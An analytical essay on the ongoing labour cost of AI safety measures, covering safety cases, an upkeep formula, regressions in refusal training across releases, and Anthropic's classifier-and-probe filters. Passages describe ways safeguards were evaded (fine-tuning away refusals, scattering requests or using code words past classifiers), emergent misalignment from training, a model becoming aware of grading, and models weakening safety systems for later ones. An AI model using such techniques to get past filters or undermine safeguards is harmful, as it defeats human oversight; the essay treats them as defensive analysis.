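In the drone project, debt meant requirements that somebody had written down and planned to meet. In *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define it more broadly as any gap between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. They argue that this debt is growing quickly in the most advanced systems because developers racing to release new capabilities often choose safety measures that won't scale to more advanced and less transparent models.

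Like other technical debt, an open safety gap has principal and interest. It also creates exposure, the harm that could happen before somebody closes the gap. A developer's budget includes the principal and interest but leaves out much of the exposure.

Wallich and Douglas list four properties that make AI safety debt harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. Capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, so the gap may widen after somebody has estimated its cost. Closing it may require solving an open scientific problem, in which case the principal is unknown. The harm falls largely on third parties, which weakens the developer's incentive to pay. Finally, attackers, and perhaps AI systems themselves, may exploit the gap. Attackers search for holes in a cyber safeguard, whereas people run into a bug in a payroll program by chance.

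They propose that developers keep a register of "debt cards", each of which connects a safety claim with the evidence for it and the organisation's decisions about it. Suppose a company says that its chatbot doesn't help with cyberattacks, and supports this with a test in which the bot refused nearly all harmful questions. Later it lets the same model run code and browse the web as an agent. The model still passes the test, but the test no longer covers most of what the product can do. An invented card for this gap might look like this:

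| Entry | Chatbot that became an agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | The product does not help with cyberattacks |
| Evidence | Refusal test on single questions, from before the model had tools |
| Gap | No test of long tasks that involve code and a browser |
| Principal | 16 person-weeks to build such a test |
| Interest | 2 person-weeks per release spent checking logs by hand |
| Exposure | An attacker could split an intrusion into harmless-looking steps |
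| Decision | Limit the agent to vetted customers, and review in 90 days |

The missing test would take eight releases to save as much labour as it takes to build. If labour were the only concern, a company that expected to replace the product sooner could reasonably leave the test unbuilt. The reason to build it anyway is the exposure, which a register of engineering hours alone would leave out.

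Developers already have safety policies and risk reports, so the cards could just add paperwork. Wallich and Douglas reply that their register complements existing governance because it collects gaps from the bottom up, prompts people to ask in advance how their evidence will degrade, and deals better with uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues say that safety cases help only in organisations that treat them as a way to understand risk rather than a compliance exercise, and the same is presumably true of debt cards.

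Another objection is that future AI will make the debt much less work to repay. For some gaps, this could be a good reason to wait. If a later model cut the work on the missing agent test from 16 person-weeks to four, waiting three releases would save 12 person-weeks and add six in interest. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the savings exceed the interest plus the expected harm. But the expected harm may grow in the meantime, because the progress that makes repairs easier also makes the unprotected models more dangerous.

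The plan also requires a developer to trust the AI that does the repairs. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model could do this deliberately, or staff could come to rely on it too much. A developer that leaves its safety gaps for AI to close should therefore start with repairs that people can check independently.

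### Safety cases go out of date

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants, where the argument largely stays the same until the next design change or certification. For AI, Lee and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution pattern", in which the developer argues after every update that the system is still acceptably safe. The developer shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that ongoing safety measurements stay within preset limits. It also keeps dated records that link the evidence to each version.

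Comparing versions can save a lot of work, since the developer can keep most of the old argument and concentrate on the differences. But small losses can add up if each model is compared only with the last. Suppose a developer accepts any model whose share of harmful requests blocked is at most one percentage point lower than the previous model's. That share could fall from 99% to 94% over five releases, with every model passing. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well would prevent this. The tests also have to be large enough to detect a decline, because Lee and colleagues' pattern requires only "no statistically significant degradation". With 100 prompts per model, even a drop from 97% to 94% would not be statistically significant.

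Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser updated their safety case as they went along. During one test, a new operator took control of a drone while the throttle on her handset was all the way down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team added a goal to the safety case requiring a drone to hover in place when a person takes over. They had no good technical solution yet, so they recorded operator training as a temporary measure.

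They also report how much labour two of their analyses took, which is rare. Their first hazard analysis took about 80 person-hours. When they extended the system to river rescues, six people spent about two and a half hours, or 15 person-hours, and came up with 66 potential hazards. That is less than a fifth of the original effort, which suggests that much of the earlier thinking carried over. But the second analysis covered only an extension of the system, and it was a first brainstorm, with more analysis to follow.

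An outside review of an AI safety case took far longer. Six people on Barrett's team each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's argument, or roughly four person-months in total for one round of comments. They found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model behaved on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

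Anthropic took about three months to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so a three-month review could end just as the next model came out. A second review would probably be quicker. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case, and the team had to reconstruct information that DeepMind hadn't published, such as a description of the whole system. Many of their criticisms were about the structure of the argument, so they would also apply to the next model's safety case unless DeepMind fixed that structure.

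Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state how long a safety case remains valid and what observations would invalidate it. DeepMind had a rule of this kind for its ability tests. If a model stayed below the alert threshold for a critical level of ability, the company assumed that no model developed before the next scheduled tests would reach that level. This reduces testing but risks missing a sudden jump in ability.

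AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. If that is still true, part of the cost of each new safety case is research, which will probably be harder to predict than the cost of routine maintenance.

### A formula for the bill

The total upkeep for one model generation is:

U = Σ [(1 − c)B + V] + I

Σ adds up the expression in square brackets for every safety technique the developer keeps. B is the cost of building the technique from scratch for the new model, and c is the technique's carry-over, so (1 − c)B is the cost of the part the developer has to redo. V is the cost of re-validation. I is the interest on all unfixed shortcuts, excluding any work already covered by B or V. Scope growth, N, is counted separately, so the whole safety bill for a release is U + N. The formula leaves out exposure because harm to other people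 isn't maintenance work.

Here is an invented example with three techniques and no interest. All costs are in person-months.

| Technique | Cost to build afresh (B) | Carry-over (c) | Re-validation (V) | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.60 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 12 | 0.50 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | | 6 | 18 |

For technique X, the developer redoes 40% of 10 person-months of work and spends two more on re-validation, which makes six.

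Suppose the next model is more complicated, so building takes 20% more work and re-validation takes 50% more. With the same carry-over, upkeep rises from 18 to 23.4 person-months. If the developer has also made its techniques more reusable, so that carry-over rises to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, upkeep falls to 16.7 person-months. The same new model can therefore increase or reduce safety upkeep, depending on how much of the old work carries over.

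Carry-over doesn't have to rise that far to stop upkeep from growing. In the original example, the developer carried over 60% of the total building work. To hold upkeep at 18 person-months, it would now need to carry over 75%. The total building work is now 36 person-months and re-validation takes nine, which leaves nine for rebuilding, or a quarter of the total.

Better reuse has a limit, though, because carry-over can't exceed 100% and doesn't reduce re-validation. If re-validation kept growing by half with each generation, it would go from six person-months to nine, then 13.5, then 20.3. By the third new model, testing alone would exceed the entire original bill, even if the developer never had to rebuild anything. In the long run, the trend in V matters more than the trend in c.

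Scope growth also adds to later upkeep. Suppose the developer spends six person-months on a new safeguard for a newly dangerous ability. That work counts as scope growth now, but the safeguard will need maintenance when the next model arrives. With a carry-over of 0.5 and one person-month of re-validation, it adds four person-months of upkeep for that model and a similar amount for later ones. If a developer keeps adding safeguards and never retires any, its total upkeep can therefore rise even if each safeguard takes less work to maintain over time.

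The formula is easiest to use if each technique can be tested separately, but entanglement makes that doubtful for techniques that share a model's weights. For example, if more refusal training changes which requests reach a classifier, someone has to test the two together, and V has to include that work.

### What evidence would pin down each term

Time sheets from the original project would give a starting figure for B, but developers would have to decide whether to include failed experiments. Including them makes the original cost look higher. It also makes carry-over look higher, because nobody repeats the failures for the next model. B also has to reflect what the work would cost today. If better tools halve the cost of writing training examples, B falls even if carry-over stays the same.

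Carry-over is the hardest term to measure because developers rarely build a technique from scratch when they could adapt an old one. Developers could log the hours they spend on adaptation and compare them with an estimate for a fresh build. Researchers outside the companies can measure how well an old technique works on a new model, but a drop in performance doesn't determine the cost of fixing it. A classifier that catches 90% as many attacks as before may need an afternoon's adjustment or complete retraining.

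To estimate V, a developer would have to record the staff time, computing and outside reviews that went into testing techniques it hadn't changed. Public figures cover only parts of this, such as the 74 hours one firm spent attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. A register of debt cards could supply I, if staff recorded the time they lost to each gap. Estimating N requires a dated list of new safeguards and the abilities that made them necessary. Without that list, a company could make its upkeep look lower by calling some of it new protection.

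To forecast the next bill, a developer would need to know how the current one splits between rebuilding and re-validation. In the invented example, the 18 person-months were 12 for rebuilding and six for re-validation. Another developer whose techniques took the same work to build might spend six on rebuilding and 12 on re-validation. Their bills would be identical this time, but if the work of building then rose by 20% and the work of re-validation by 50%, the first developer would need 23.4 person-months for the next model and the second 25.2.

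## Refusal training, which is run again for every set of weights

Refusal training is mostly a rebuilding cost. A developer can reuse the rules, prompts and software from earlier training, but has to train the behaviour into each new model.

### From a written rule to trained behaviour

Refusal training starts with a written policy. For illegal drugs, the right policy isn't obvious. If the model refuses outright, someone who will take the drug anyway could miss life-saving advice, but very detailed advice amounts to instructions. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the limits in the model's system prompt. The model should decline to give doses, timing, ways of taking a drug or combinations of drugs, even if the user says the aim is harm reduction, but should still give information that could save a life in the moment.

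A rule like this is plain text, so it carries over to any model until the developer changes it. OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained its earlier models either to comply or to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", the most helpful answers that stay within the policy. After such a change, some of the old example refusals no longer show the behavior the developer wants.

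Next, the developer needs prompts, including clearly harmful requests, harmless requests on the same subjects, and borderline cases. Most of these stay useful, but some become outdated. For Fable 5, Anthropic updated its test prompts about violence to focus less on speeches that justify it and more on planning, such as choosing weapons and avoiding detection. Training prompts presumably need similar updates. Some prompts also become too easy, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from the difference between its better and worse answers to a prompt, and it learns almost nothing from a prompt it always answers well.

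Example answers are less reusable than prompts. A developer could train a new model to imitate answers written for the old one, but the new model would then pick up the old model's mistakes and outdated facts. For example, NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, has closed its helpline. Anthropic uses its system prompt to direct people to another organisation's helpline, because the model may still recommend NEDA's without that prompt. Any stored answer that mentions the old helpline would need the same correction.

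Reinforcement learning also needs people or other models to grade answers. Human ratings of an old model's answers are less informative about a new model that makes different mistakes. A grading model can score new answers immediately, but somebody has to check that the new model hasn't learned to get high scores without answering well. This is a practical concern because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 became more aware of being graded as its training went on.

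Developers can reuse the training software for a new model, but they have to repeat the training run, which takes computing time. They may need several attempts to balance refusals against everything else the model is learning.

Finally, the developer tests the result for both harmful compliance and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. It needs both tests because a model that refused everything would pass the first. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas in seven languages, with and without a system prompt, which makes 224 combinations for each type of request. Each added policy area creates 14 more. Software can do most of the grading, but Anthropic's policy experts must also read transcripts from every new model to find out how its behaviour differs from the old one's.

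Carry-over can still be high when measured in labour. In an invented example, the policy, prompts, graders and software took 16 person-months to build, and the first round of training took four. If the next model needs two person-months to update that material and four for training, the total falls from 20 person-months to six. The carry-over is therefore 70%, even though none of the old training is in the new weights.

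### Putting more of the work into the rules

Developers have tried to make the reusable part larger. In 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces human ratings of harmfulness with a written list of principles. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI uses the same principles to compare answers.

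OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, also teaches the model what the rules say. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, generates the training examples, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. It receives a prompt with the relevant part of the safety policy and produces an answer and reasoning that refers to the policy. Another model, which can also read the policy, grades the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the best examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a grader that has the policy.

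Both methods make example answers cheap to replace. If a developer changes its rule about drugs, it can edit the text and generate new answers instead of paying people to find and rewrite the old ones. It still has to pay for computing and for checking the results.

How much these methods save depends on whether the same text produces the same behaviour in a new model. There is some reason to expect that it will, because more capable models should be better at understanding written rules. But Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 did not refuse equally well, even though Anthropic describes their post-training in nearly the same words, as an effort to align the model with the values in its constitution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next generation on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found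 no meaningful differences between the training summary in the new system card and earlier ones. These summaries are short, so Anthropic may have changed a good deal that it left out of them.

### Did Fable 5.1 get worse at refusing?

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic published the following results for four recent models. The harmless-response rate is the share of clearly harmful prompts where the model did not help with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that the model refused. "Bare" means without a system prompt, and claude.ai is the company's consumer site.

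| Model (2026) | Harmless responses, bare | Over-refusals, bare | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 99.54% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | 96.67% ± 0.15 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 99.20% ± 0.07 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | 98.54% ± 0.14 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 0% | 99.53% ± 0.08 | 0.34% ± 0.06 |

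The harmless-response rate of the bare models fell with each release. The table mixes three product lines, but most models also scored lower than their own predecessors. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reported a drop of about one percentage point from Sonnet 4.6, which had scored 97.71%. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 scored 1.1 points below Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 scored 2.3 points below Fable 5. The exception was Mythos 5, which scored 97.09%, up from 95.86% for Mythos Preview.

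The change in Fable 5.1 looks larger if we count failures. The bare model gave some help with 5.33% of the harmful prompts, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5, an increase of nearly three quarters.

Illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to make the injection safer.

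Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop of 2.27 points, because the margins for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 combine to only about 0.76 points (the square root of 0.21² + 0.73²). But these margins don't account for randomness in training, which can cause two runs of the same method to produce models that refuse at different rates. To measure that variation, Anthropic would have to train Fable 5.1 several times, which would be extremely expensive. The drop is therefore probably real for the weights Anthropic released, but it doesn't prove that the training method got worse.

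Changes to the test make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. In 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 98.76% for Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The Opus 4.6 card then introduced harder safeguard tests. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, that release added a category for illegal drugs, which has since produced many of the failures. The same model, Mythos Preview, scored 97.84% at launch and 95.86% in the later Fable 5 card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations.

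A changed trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones explains the lower harmless-response rates better than noise does, though it doesn't fit every model. A model that refuses less often will usually help with more harmful requests too. Opus 5 fits this pattern: its harmless-response rate dropped while its over-refusals fell to 0.09%, from 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 got worse on both measures. Its over-refusals rose from 0.40% to 0.59%, mostly because it was more cautious about explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulation. Fable 5.1 had almost no room to reduce over-refusals, because Fable 5 already refused only one harmless prompt in 10,000.

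But a test of clearly harmless prompts can't detect whether a model has become more permissive in borderline cases, and many of Fable 5.1's failures were borderline. Anthropic says it deliberately grades conservatively to see a wider variety of possible failures. Many of the flagged answers about drugs discouraged their use but failed because they included procedural detail. The bare model also refused fewer political requests, 2.1% compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5.

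Conservative grading explains only part of the result. In longer conversations, the bare model did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's reviewers also found it slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Most likely, the model did regress slightly, mostly in a known weak spot, and strict grading made the regression look somewhat larger. These are one company's results, so they don't show whether other developers' models have regressed in the same way.

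### The system prompt as a patch

The regression disappeared on claude.ai because the site's system prompt includes safety instructions that make up for much of what the weights lack. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% there and Fable 5 scored 99.54%. The prompt's effect can be even larger in long conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% of the time with it.

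A system prompt is quick to change, and its text can be reused with a new model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept its existing instructions on disordered eating without adding any. But the system prompt also raised Fable 5.1's over-refusals from zero to 0.34%, and it doesn't protect businesses that reach the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software. Anthropic encourages those businesses to add comparable safeguards, which leaves each of them to write and re-test its own prompt.

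Some behaviours also persist despite the patch. Fable 5 sometimes told users that self-harm was an effective way of coping. Anthropic found that instructions did relatively little to stop this, and said it would consider addressing it in training for future models. Fable 5.1 still tended to do it, so Anthropic added another instruction, which only partly helped. Other problems did improve in the weights. For example, Fable 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to suggest clinically contested substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes.

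The drug problem resembles technical debt because it creates recurring work until it is fixed. Anthropic had already discussed it for Opus 4.8, and it came up again for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. In June, Anthropic called it a priority to train future models to make the distinction it had written into Fable 5's prompt. Until that training works, staff have to check with each release whether the prompt still compensates for the problem.

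Unlike an ordinary software repair, a successful fix in training wouldn't be permanent, because the next set of weights would have to learn the distinction again. The developer could reuse the prompts and graders from the first fix, so the second should take less effort.

The prompt also tends to gain instructions over time. Anthropic added rules about drugs and self-harm for Fable 5, more about self-harm and diagnosis for Opus 5, and another about self-harm for Fable 5.1. Unless staff merge or remove old rules, they will have more text to check against each new model.

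### What later training and long conversations can undo

Refusal behaviour can also weaken after the developer has trained it, because further training changes the same weights. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

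Refusal tests can also miss some of the damage. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious or alarming answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It still refused most requests that were directly harmful, so a standard refusal test would have shown little sign of the problem.

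Developers face the same risk when they train a model to write code or operate a computer. They can mix refusal examples into that training or add more refusal training afterwards, but either way they have to test the final weights. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on the final snapshot of Fable 5.1.

Tests of models acting as agents suggest that the effect isn't always negative. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, such as collecting information about private individuals. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 did slightly worse on harmful questions in chat. Refusal in chat and refusal in agent tasks can evidently change in opposite directions, so a developer has to test both.

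Long conversations need separate tests too. Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. Opus 4.6 played this role in the tests of Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so this part of the test carried over. The bare Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single risky prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 60% in conversations. The two tests use different grading rules, so length alone may not account for the gap, but the single-prompt score is clearly a poor guide to how the model handles a long conversation.

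The same reviews show that a strength can fade from one model to the next. In June, reviewers thought Mythos 5's clearest strength was judging a conversation as a whole. It detected when a series of innocent-looking requests added up to something harmful, and it took earlier messages into account when a user tried to "start fresh". In September, they listed the reliability of Mythos 5.1's judgement over long conversations as an area for further work. The new model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes complied after first refusing.

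## Classifiers and probes placed around the model

To block help with weapons and cyberattacks, developers use a filter around the model as well as refusal training and a system prompt. The filter can stop an exchange even if the model would have helped. It is separate from the model's weights, so a developer should be able to keep more of it than of the refusal training for the next release.

### The path of a request

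Fable 5.1's cyber filter has two stages, according to Anthropic. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. If the probe flags an exchange, the system passes it to a trained classifier and then combines the two results to decide whether to block.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe the design in detail. Their probe multiplies each activation by a number learned in training and adds up the results, which gives a harm score for every token. The system keeps a running average of these scores, so that one alarming word can't trigger it. If the average crosses a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange and produces its own score. The final score is:

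final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a student pastes in a chemistry question full of worrying terms, and the probe gives it a score of 2.0, high enough to trigger the classifier. The classifier reads the whole question and gives it −3.0, where negative means probably harmless. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35, or −0.25. If the system blocks anything above zero, the student gets an answer.

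Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the probe would send about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the classifier, and the system would refuse 500. So many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check by the classifier.

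A probe can also check everything, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Which parts fit the next model

A text classifier reads text, so it can guard any model that produces text. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this when they compared a classifier guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with another guarding Claude Opus 4. They argued that the difference between the models hardly mattered, because earlier work had found that the system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the classifier.

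Developers can't reuse a probe on a new model the way they can a classifier. Each number the probe has learned applies to a particular position in the model's activations, and after retraining, that position may respond to something else. Anthropic faced this problem when it invited outsiders to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards, because most of them attacked a copy on Opus 4.8. Anthropic used the same classifier for both models but trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data, so it warned that the two systems were similar but not identical.

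Refitting a probe should take little work, since the labelled examples can be reused. Engineers run them through the new model, record the activations and fit the probe to the labels. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their examples, and using more didn't help. They could also train several versions of the probe at once and use an existing classifier to supply the labels. Checking the refitted probe will probably take more work.

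The thresholds also need rechecking, because a refitted probe may give the same exchanges higher or lower scores. That changes how many exchanges reach the classifier and upsets the 55:45 weighting. Sculley and colleagues described this problem with fixed thresholds in 2015. Developers can reuse the procedure for setting a threshold even if the old number no longer works. In their experiments, for example, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

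| Part of the filter | What it depends on | Work when the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The developer's policy | None, unless the policy or the model's abilities change |
| Labelled examples | The rules and known attacks | Little, apart from new kinds of use |
| Text classifier | The kind of text it has to read | Re-validation, sometimes retraining |
| Probe | One set of weights | Refitting and re-validation |
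| Thresholds and weighting | The scores of both detectors | Resetting |

Even the text classifier isn't fully independent of the model, because a stronger model produces different text. Anthropic weighted the training data for Fable 5's cyber classifiers toward long agentic tasks, since those make large-scale abuse possible. Training data drawn from short chat answers would have contained few examples of such tasks.

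A model's new abilities can also make the old rules too narrow. Anthropic had long blocked a small set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because the model could do more scientific work. It therefore extended the filter to most of biology and chemistry.

### Constitutional Classifiers as a maintenance record

Anthropic has published two versions of its main filter design, which together give an unusually full record of how one safeguard changed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of what the filter should allow and forbid. For example, the filter should allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write large numbers of sample requests and answers, which software translates and rewrites in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains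 one classifier on requests and another on answers.

This design makes part of the upkeep easy. Staff can cover a new attack or change a rule by editing the list and generating new examples, much as they can with constitutional AI. They still have to retrain and test the classifiers.

An early prototype resisted attackers well but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. The improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

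Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in code words, which a classifier could not interpret without the question. Both tricks worked because the filter checked requests and answers separately.

The tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were still worried, because the gap between the two scores suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's abilities less.

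The repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the request as context. The standard classifier for requests worked in this role without special training. But it was larger than the old classifier for answers, so the repaired filter cost 50% more to run than the system it replaced.

The next two changes brought the cost down. First, the researchers added a cascade, in which a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, reads everything and passes only the suspicious tenth to the large one. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4. Updating the large classifier accounted for a factor of three, so routine modernisation saved more than the cascade, which accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

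Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reduced the cost by another factor of eight. They also used the probe's output in the final decision, because it tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. The combination caught more attacks than either alone.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score while the model is still writing. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless question and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate for the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers' method gives the most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. Removing either feature let more attacks through.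 A team that refits the probe for a new model can reuse both, so almost none of this research has to be repeated.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
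| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are too large to doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the reward scheme and half of the questions between tests. Experts working outside the reward scheme found ways around the whole cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The results better support the claim that the cheaper filter is about as strong as the more expensive one than the claim that it is much stronger.

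The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software can let attackers through even if the classifiers are perfect, so they recommend testing the system end to end. A developer therefore has to re-validate a filter after changing either the model or the software that serves it.

### What the filter costs to run

According to Anthropic's post about the research, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new filter adds roughly 1% to the computing costs of the model it protects. The paper's table gives 3.5%, but that is a percentage of the old filter's computing costs. If the old filter added 23.7% to the model's costs, the new one adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, which is close to the post's figure.

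The match is only approximate, because the paper used its own implementation of the old filter. The post's figure also covers only Opus 4 traffic. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model than to the cost of a large one. For example, a filter that costs one cent per request adds 1% if the model costs a dollar per request and 5% if it costs 20 cents.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that classifiers against biological weapons were close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A filter that makes up 5% of the total adds about 5.3% to the cost of the model alone. As a share of the total cost, the 2025 filter would have been about 19%. Amodei didn't say which models or which version of the filter he meant, so smaller models or older filters could explain why his figure is higher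 than 1%.

Amodei also wrote that the expense reduces Anthropic's margins, and he worries that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers. Competitors have much less reason to remove a classifier that adds 1% than one that adds 24%.

The reported drop in refusals needs a similar correction. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old filter on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%, and from that baseline refusals fell by about a third. The cascade without a probe refused only 0.036%, so adding the probe made the filter use far less compute but slightly more likely to refuse.

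That step also increased upkeep. The cascade consisted entirely of text classifiers, which Anthropic could in principle have moved to the next model and re-tested, but it has to refit the probe for every new set of weights. Anthropic accepted more work per release in exchange for a much lower cost per request, which makes sense for a company with heavy traffic. A developer with many models and few users might do better to keep the text classifiers.

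### Retuning between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad enough to cover a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who got just past one would still be some way from anything dangerous. In early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

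Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The crude filter it used instead was a form of technical debt. It did not leave a gap in safety, but it blocked questions that a more precise filter would have allowed.

Anthropic's repair of the cyber filter took less than three weeks, from the government's order on 12 June to the announcement on 30 June, but it caused more false alarms. The August revision of the biology filter reduced false alarms but didn't open up professional research, so questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still triggered the filter.

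Meanwhile, Anthropic changed what it wanted the cyber filter to block. The filter on Opus 5, released in July, allowed the model to look for security flaws in source code but still blocked it from doing so in compiled programs, the form in which users receive software. Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. It applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 in September.

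Anthropic thus reused its safeguards in different ways across the two Fable models. For biology, it kept the August safeguards, although it would still have had to refit any probe they contain. For cybersecurity, it kept the two-stage design and described the training data in almost the same words as before, but it changed which uses were allowed and retuned the classifiers to match.

As a result, people who use Fable 5.1 for programming can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filter, according to Anthropic. Some of that drop comes from the filter making fewer mistakes and some from Anthropic allowing what it used to block, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone. Anthropic's baseline is the "previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those include the classifier from the end of June, part of the improvement also comes from undoing that repair's side effects.

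Anthropic tested the change partly on a sample of cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, then measured how many of them each filter blocked. It found that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than the filters for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Reusing old traffic saves work, but it may underrepresent the harder jobs that people bring to a stronger model.

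Fable 5.1 remained stricter than Opus 5 because it was better at cyberattacks, and Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for it. The burden of classifiers can therefore grow with a model's ability, even if the classifiers keep improving. Each stronger model makes a missed attack more harmful, so the developer may set a more cautious threshold and block more innocent work. This burden falls mostly on users, and a developer's record of hours or computing wouldn't include it.

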